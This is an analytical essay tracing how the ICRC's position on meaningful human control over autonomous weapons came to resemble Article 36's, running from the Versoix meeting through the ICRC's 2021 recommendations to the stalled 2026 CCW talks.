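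Some participants at Versoix thought existing IHL was enough if states carried out legal reviews of new weapons properly. Others objected that reviews are unilateral and far from transparent. One speaker, evidently Zhang Xinli of China's defence ministry, warned that too much emphasis on national reviews could provide a legal pretext for weapons that nobody should develop.

Moyes objected that reviewers check a weapon against rules about attacks, so the test becomes easier to pass if the weapon leads to a broader idea of what counts as an attack. A reviewer could still insist on a narrow reading and reject the weapon, but no shared standard requires this. Article 36 added in an April 2016 briefing paper that fewer than thirty states were known to have review procedures, that they had no duty to publish the results, and that no international body checked them. These are good reasons not to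 leave the limits to reviewers alone, and also to improve reviews, which Article 36 supported.

*Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*, an article on the website of the Australian Army's research centre, argues that commanders supply the necessary human control whenever they comply with the existing rules on targeting. It also says that they usually consider precautions when planning an overall attack, not at the tactical level. If that is right, armed forces already make some of these judgements at a higher level than the one Moyes had in mind. The article still recommends that Australia include meaningful human control in its policy, because the guidance would help commanders comply with the law.

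The disagreement is partly about what kind of rule Moyes wanted. Horowitz and Scharre distinguish people who see meaningful human control as a way to comply with existing law from those who see it as a new legal principle. They ask the second group what problem would remain if an autonomous weapon could meet every existing legal requirement. Possible answers include a lack of accountability, the loss of human moral responsibility, and the danger that a malfunctioning weapon strikes many wrong targets.

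Moyes thought existing law already required human judgement over attacks, but that states needed a new commitment to keep this requirement from eroding, so he doesn't fit neatly into either group. Horowitz and Scharre's own standard shows why he worried. They want operators to have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, but nobody can say how much is enough without knowing whether the "action" is one strike or a four-hour search.

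### What counts as the attack

A participant at Versoix asked whether commanders must assess legality when they activate a weapon or before each attack. A speaker answered that every use of force must comply with IHL, but that for pre-planned attacks people make the assessment during planning. The ICRC noted in its report that it remained unclear whether activating the weapon counted as the attack, or only the weapon's use of force did.

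If activating the weapon counts as the attack, one judgement can cover everything it hits until it stops. But if every use of force is a separate attack, a person must judge each one, which would make even C-RAM hard to use. Moyes wanted a definition between these two, and later legal work has also explored intermediate definitions. The Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* describes an example by the researcher Jonathan Kwik in which the same events amount to 13 attacks if each shot counts separately and 8 if each target does. Kwik prefers an intermediate reading because narrow readings protect civilians better, while broad ones give armed forces more freedom.

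Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, without specifying their size. It contains one partial limit that Moyes didn't mention. Article 51 forbids a bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town, or in a similar concentration of civilians, as a single objective. This rule would bar a commander from counting tanks scattered around a city as one target, but it doesn't apply to tanks scattered across open country.

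Moyes acknowledged that existing law does not straightforwardly impose a very narrow limit on autonomous weapons, which weakens his legal claim considerably. The rule that a human must judge each attack excludes few weapons if a state can decide for itself how large an attack is. His argument still supports a minimum requirement that people choose a specific military objective and that the attack have some boundary. A weapon that roams indefinitely and sets its own objectives fails that requirement, while a Harpy confined to a small area for a short time may well meet it. Anything stricter is a proposal for a new rule. The best argument for such a rule is that otherwise each state will set the boundary for itself, often in secret.

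The legal scholar Masoud Zamani doubted that the phrase could provide that rule. He argued in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) that it had still not produced a clear, enforceable standard and might not hold up in combat. He preferred to use it as a framework for designing weapons and reviewing them before deployment. But reviewers would still need to know how large an area and how long a search one human judgement can cover, and Moyes had left both limits for states to negotiate.

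## How close did the ICRC's position come to Article 36's?

The ICRC raised concerns about autonomous weapons before Article 36 had a phrase for the problem. In 2011 it warned that programming a truly autonomous weapon to implement IHL would be a monumental challenge and might prove impossible. The weapon would have to tell a combatant from a hunter and an active fighter from a wounded one, and weigh civilian harm against military advantage as circumstances changed. The ICRC also asked whether it was morally acceptable to leave life-and-death choices to machines, and who would be responsible if a machine committed a war crime. It expected conclusive answers to take some time.

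Much of this was about whether a machine could follow the law, which can make the problem look like one that engineers might solve. Nash and Moyes later objected to this way of talking because they thought only people apply the law.

By 2015 the ICRC had moved closer to Article 36's position. It still doubted that autonomous weapons could comply with IHL except in the narrowest scenarios and simplest environments, but it now concluded that people would have to keep overall control or oversight over selecting and attacking targets. It put the phrase "meaningful human control" at the head of its advice to states before Moyes spoke at Versoix. It also asked states to take concrete steps to prevent the loss of human control and to share what limits they placed on their existing weapons.

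However, the ICRC wrote of control over "the use of force in armed conflict", not over individual attacks. Article 36 had complained a year earlier that people were leaving out this reference to individual attacks. The ICRC also said that the kind and degree of control would depend on the weapon, its task, its surroundings and its targets, which left open what makes control meaningful.

### Five elements of control

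The ICRC gave a partial answer in its background paper for Versoix. It named three reasons for keeping human control: compliance with IHL, ethics, and the armed forces' own interest in commanding their weapons. It treated "meaningful", "appropriate" and "effective" as synonyms at this early stage of the debate, and used "meaningful" itself. It then listed five elements that may determine whether control is meaningful. They overlap with Article 36's list of 2013 and with the one Moyes presented at Versoix:

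| Element | Article 36, April 2013 | ICRC, 2016 | Moyes, Versoix 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Not listed | In the expected circumstances of use | Part of the requirement for the technology |
| Reliability | Not listed | In the expected circumstances of use | Part of the requirement for the technology, with safe failure and transparency |
| Human action | A positive step to start the attack | Intervention during development, deployment and use | Timely judgement before activation, and a way to stop longer operations |
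| Information | Target area, reason for the target, objectives, effects | How the weapon works and where it will operate | Intended outcome, targets, type of force, surroundings |
| Accountability | Those who assess the information and carry out the attack | For how the weapon functioned, after its use | The commander and the wider organisation |

In the paper's notes, the ICRC credited Article 36 with coining the phrase. In the note on the five elements, it cited Article 36's list of April 2013, a talk Maya Brehm gave at the CCW in April 2015, Horowitz and Scharre, and UNIDIR. Brehm had represented Article 36 at a UN briefing in 2013.

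Article 36's list includes three of the elements. UNIDIR had discussed predictability, and Horowitz and Scharre wanted designers to build and test weapons in a way that ensures effective control, which is close to asking for reliability. The ICRC therefore seems to have drawn on several sources, the earliest of which was Article 36's list.

The ICRC circulated the paper before the meeting but published only an edited version, in August 2016, so it could have added the notes on human control after hearing Moyes. This seems unlikely, because the notes cite nothing later than 2015, and an editor working that summer could have cited Moyes's chapter in the same volume.

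If the five elements were also in the original, Moyes could have read them before he spoke. He had added predictability and reliability to his own list since 2013, so he and the ICRC may have influenced each other. Or both may have taken these two ideas from the same earlier publications.

The lists differ most on what the human has to do. Article 36 wanted a person to start each attack, and Moyes wanted a timely human judgement about it. The ICRC's list includes intervention during the weapon's development, so a programmer's work years before the battle would contribute to human control. The ICRC divided a weapon's life into development, deployment and operation, and raised but did not answer the question of whether control in the first two stages could make up for little or none while the weapon selects and attacks its targets.

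### The advice of April 2016

On 11 April, less than four weeks after Versoix, the ICRC (2016) submitted a paper of "Views" to the CCW's expert meeting, which it said it had written in light of the discussions there. In the paper, it recommended a way to answer a question it had put to states two years earlier, which was what meaningful human control is.

It described several options for states. They could improve their legal reviews of new weapons, define "lethal autonomous weapon systems" as the problematic ones and set limits on those, or work out the parameters of human control from IHL and ethics and use these to limit autonomy. The ICRC favoured the last option, alongside better legal reviews.

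This was close to Moyes's proposal to define unacceptable weapons as those that lack the necessary human control. The ICRC also thought that defining the problematic weapons and working out the parameters of control might lead to the same result.

The "Views" repeat the five elements and describe them as considerations that others had suggested, without crediting Article 36 or anyone else. The missing credit means little, because the paper's only footnote refers to the ICRC's own 2014 report. The ICRC probably reused its own text, since the wording is almost identical to that of the background paper and the list doesn't include the safe failure and transparency that Moyes had asked for.

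Both Moyes and the ICRC worried about weapons that search for targets over wide areas, but for different reasons. The ICRC thought nobody could predict when and where such a weapon would strike, while Moyes feared commanders would count the whole search as one attack. Participants at the ICRC's 2014 meeting had already identified area and time as limits on acceptable autonomy, so the ICRC did not need Moyes to point out the danger.

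The same is true of the premise that IHL binds people. The ICRC wrote in April 2016 that human fighters cannot transfer their legal obligations to a machine, but it had already heard the premise from Marco Sassòli in 2014.

### Where the ICRC held back

Moyes's central claim was that a person must judge each attack. The ICRC did not take a position on this, even after hearing Moyes. In the background paper, it asked whether it was enough for a person to program the weapon and decide to deploy it, or whether someone also had to judge each attack. It repeated the question in almost the same words in the "Views". It said that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions require "a certain level of human control over attacks", but it did not say what level, or how large an attack could be.

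The ICRC relied more on predictability. It gave the example of a stationary missile-defence system that performs one task for a short time in uncluttered surroundings. In a legal assessment, this weapon might be predictable enough for its operator to be responsible for what it does. The assessment might be very different for a mobile weapon that has several tasks and many types of target, and operates for a long time in a cluttered place. The ICRC also expected weapons that learn, or set their own goals, to be unpredictable by nature.

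On this approach, human intervention is partly a way to reduce the risk when a weapon becomes less predictable, so a highly predictable weapon might need little of it. Moyes also asked for predictability, but he would still have required a new judgement for each attack. The ICRC was arguably closer on this point to Alan Schuller's standard of reasonable prediction.

The ICRC and Article 36 also disagreed about definitions. The ICRC kept its broad one, which includes lawful existing weapons, while Moyes's covered only unacceptable weapons. Both organisations wanted to learn from the weapons states already had, but a state could accept the ICRC's definition without conceding that any weapon should be illegal.

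Moyes had doubted that legal reviews could set the limits. The ICRC called reviews a critical measure and saw efforts to strengthen them as a complement to international talks. It acknowledged that few states carried them out and that there were no standard methods for testing how predictable or reliable an autonomous weapon is. Article 36 also supported better reviews, so the two organisations differed here mainly in emphasis.

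The two organisations differed more over a treaty. Article 36 had wanted one since 2013. In April 2016 the ICRC mentioned "possible regulation or prohibition" but did not call for new law.

### The recommendations of 2021

The ICRC's technical work made its position stricter. In June 2018 it held a round table with independent experts in autonomy, AI and robotics. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) drew on that meeting and distinguished between predicting the process by which a system works and predicting its outcome. Every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable in its outcome, because its surroundings trigger it. Machine learning makes the process unpredictable as well, since users often can't tell how the system reached its output.

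Limits on the task, setting, time and area can make the outcome more predictable, though they don't explain the process. The ICRC also called human supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate the weapon "absolute minimum requirements". A supervisor would need an understanding of the situation, enough time to act and a working link to the weapon. In 2016, Moyes had been less sure about intervention.

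Until 2021 the ICRC did not say whether the limits should be binding law, policy standards or shared practices. On 12 May the ICRC (2021) recommended binding rules, which would:

- prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain
- prohibit autonomous weapons that target people
- restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area, scale and situation of use, and require effective supervision and a way to intervene and deactivate them

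This brought the ICRC much closer to Article 36's position on individual attacks. The ICRC wanted the limits on duration, area and scale partly to enable "human judgement and control in relation to a specific attack". Scale includes the number of strikes, so these limits also address Moyes's fear that one judgement would come to cover more and more strikes.

But the recommendations contain no figures and don't specify how large an attack may be. The ICRC described a user who makes legal determinations "upon launching an attack", though later events may invalidate them before the weapon strikes. It seems to have assumed that an attack begins at launch and can include many strikes. One judgement could then cover all the strikes if the limits were tight enough to keep it valid. Moyes had accepted something similar for a group of vehicles in one bounded area.

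The ICRC gave both ethical and legal reasons for prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people. Its ethical argument was that such weapons reduce a human life to sensor data, with no one deliberating about the particular person. Its legal argument was that a person's status depends on conduct and intent, and can change quickly. A soldier who is wounded or surrenders becomes protected, and there are many ways to surrender. The ICRC thought a "target profile", the set of technical indicators that stands in for a target, could not capture this. It cited the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines as a precedent.

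In this part of the paper, the ICRC cited Article 36's November 2019 policy note *Targeting People*, beside a Human Rights Watch report, as an example of civil society raising the ethical concern. The citation shows that the ICRC knew of the note, but not that it took the proposed prohibition from it. In 2018 the ICRC had raised its own concerns about weapons that target people. The paper's definition of a target profile also resembles the "proxy indicator" that Article 36 described in 2013, but the ICRC cited no source for it.

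Article 36 welcomed the new position. In *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, it pointed to a "similar structure" of prohibitions and regulations in its own framing of the issue, and saw the same structure in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' treaty proposals and an opinion from the French defence ministry's ethics committee. It described this as an emerging consensus and claimed no credit for the ICRC's decision.

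The ICRC had said that its prohibition matched present practice, because it knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people apart from landmines. Article 36 also quoted a UN panel's report that seems to conflict with this argument. The report said that during fighting in Libya in March 2020, drones or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 "hunted down" convoys and retreating forces. The quoted passage doesn't make clear which of these weapons struck people, or whether they did so without an operator.

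The ICRC and Article 36 still differed over how to write human control into law. Article 36 wanted an explicit obligation. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC said that the need for control should guide the drafting and interpretation of a treaty, even if the treaty did not include "human control" as a requirement. A state could therefore meet the ICRC's demands by accepting strict limits on targets, time and area, without agreeing on what "human control" means.

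### The talks in 2026

The ICRC pressed for the treaty over the following years. In October 2023 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to start negotiations and finish them by 2026 (Global Issues, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Governments had not begun by June 2026, and the ICRC (2026) asked them to use that year's CCW review conference to launch negotiations on a new protocol. Guterres and Spoljaric repeated their appeal in August and said the risks had "intensified" (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross call for international rules*).

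By 2026, the CCW's expert group had drafted a set of elements for a future instrument. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called them a strong and sufficient basis for negotiations. The draft required human judgement and control, with specific measures for putting this into practice. The ICRC now described this requirement as essential, which brought its position closer to the obligation Article 36 had proposed in 2013.

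The ICRC also wanted two rules that the draft lacked. One would prohibit systems that can be triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The other would allow autonomous weapons to strike only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The chair's earlier drafts had contained this restriction.

The ICRC explained the restriction with the example of a civilian bus. An army may use the bus to carry troops, which makes it a lawful target, and then return it to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to change status. Moyes had argued at Versoix that the possibility of such changes called for a timely human judgement. The ICRC's restriction would reduce the need for that judgement by excluding the targets whose status changes most easily.

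The talks then went badly for supporters of a treaty. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold, who writes for Lex International and favours binding rules, wrote that the expert group adopted a heavily weakened report in September. He also followed the review conference in Geneva in November, where a clear majority early in the week backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At the midpoint, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

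But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. According to Løvold, the majority kept making concessions on the last night to win over Russia and the United States. The proposed protocol became "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still provided for negotiating an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

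The states finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. The ICRC (2026) regretted that they had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Løvold concluded that governments serious about binding rules would now have to pursue them outside the CCW.
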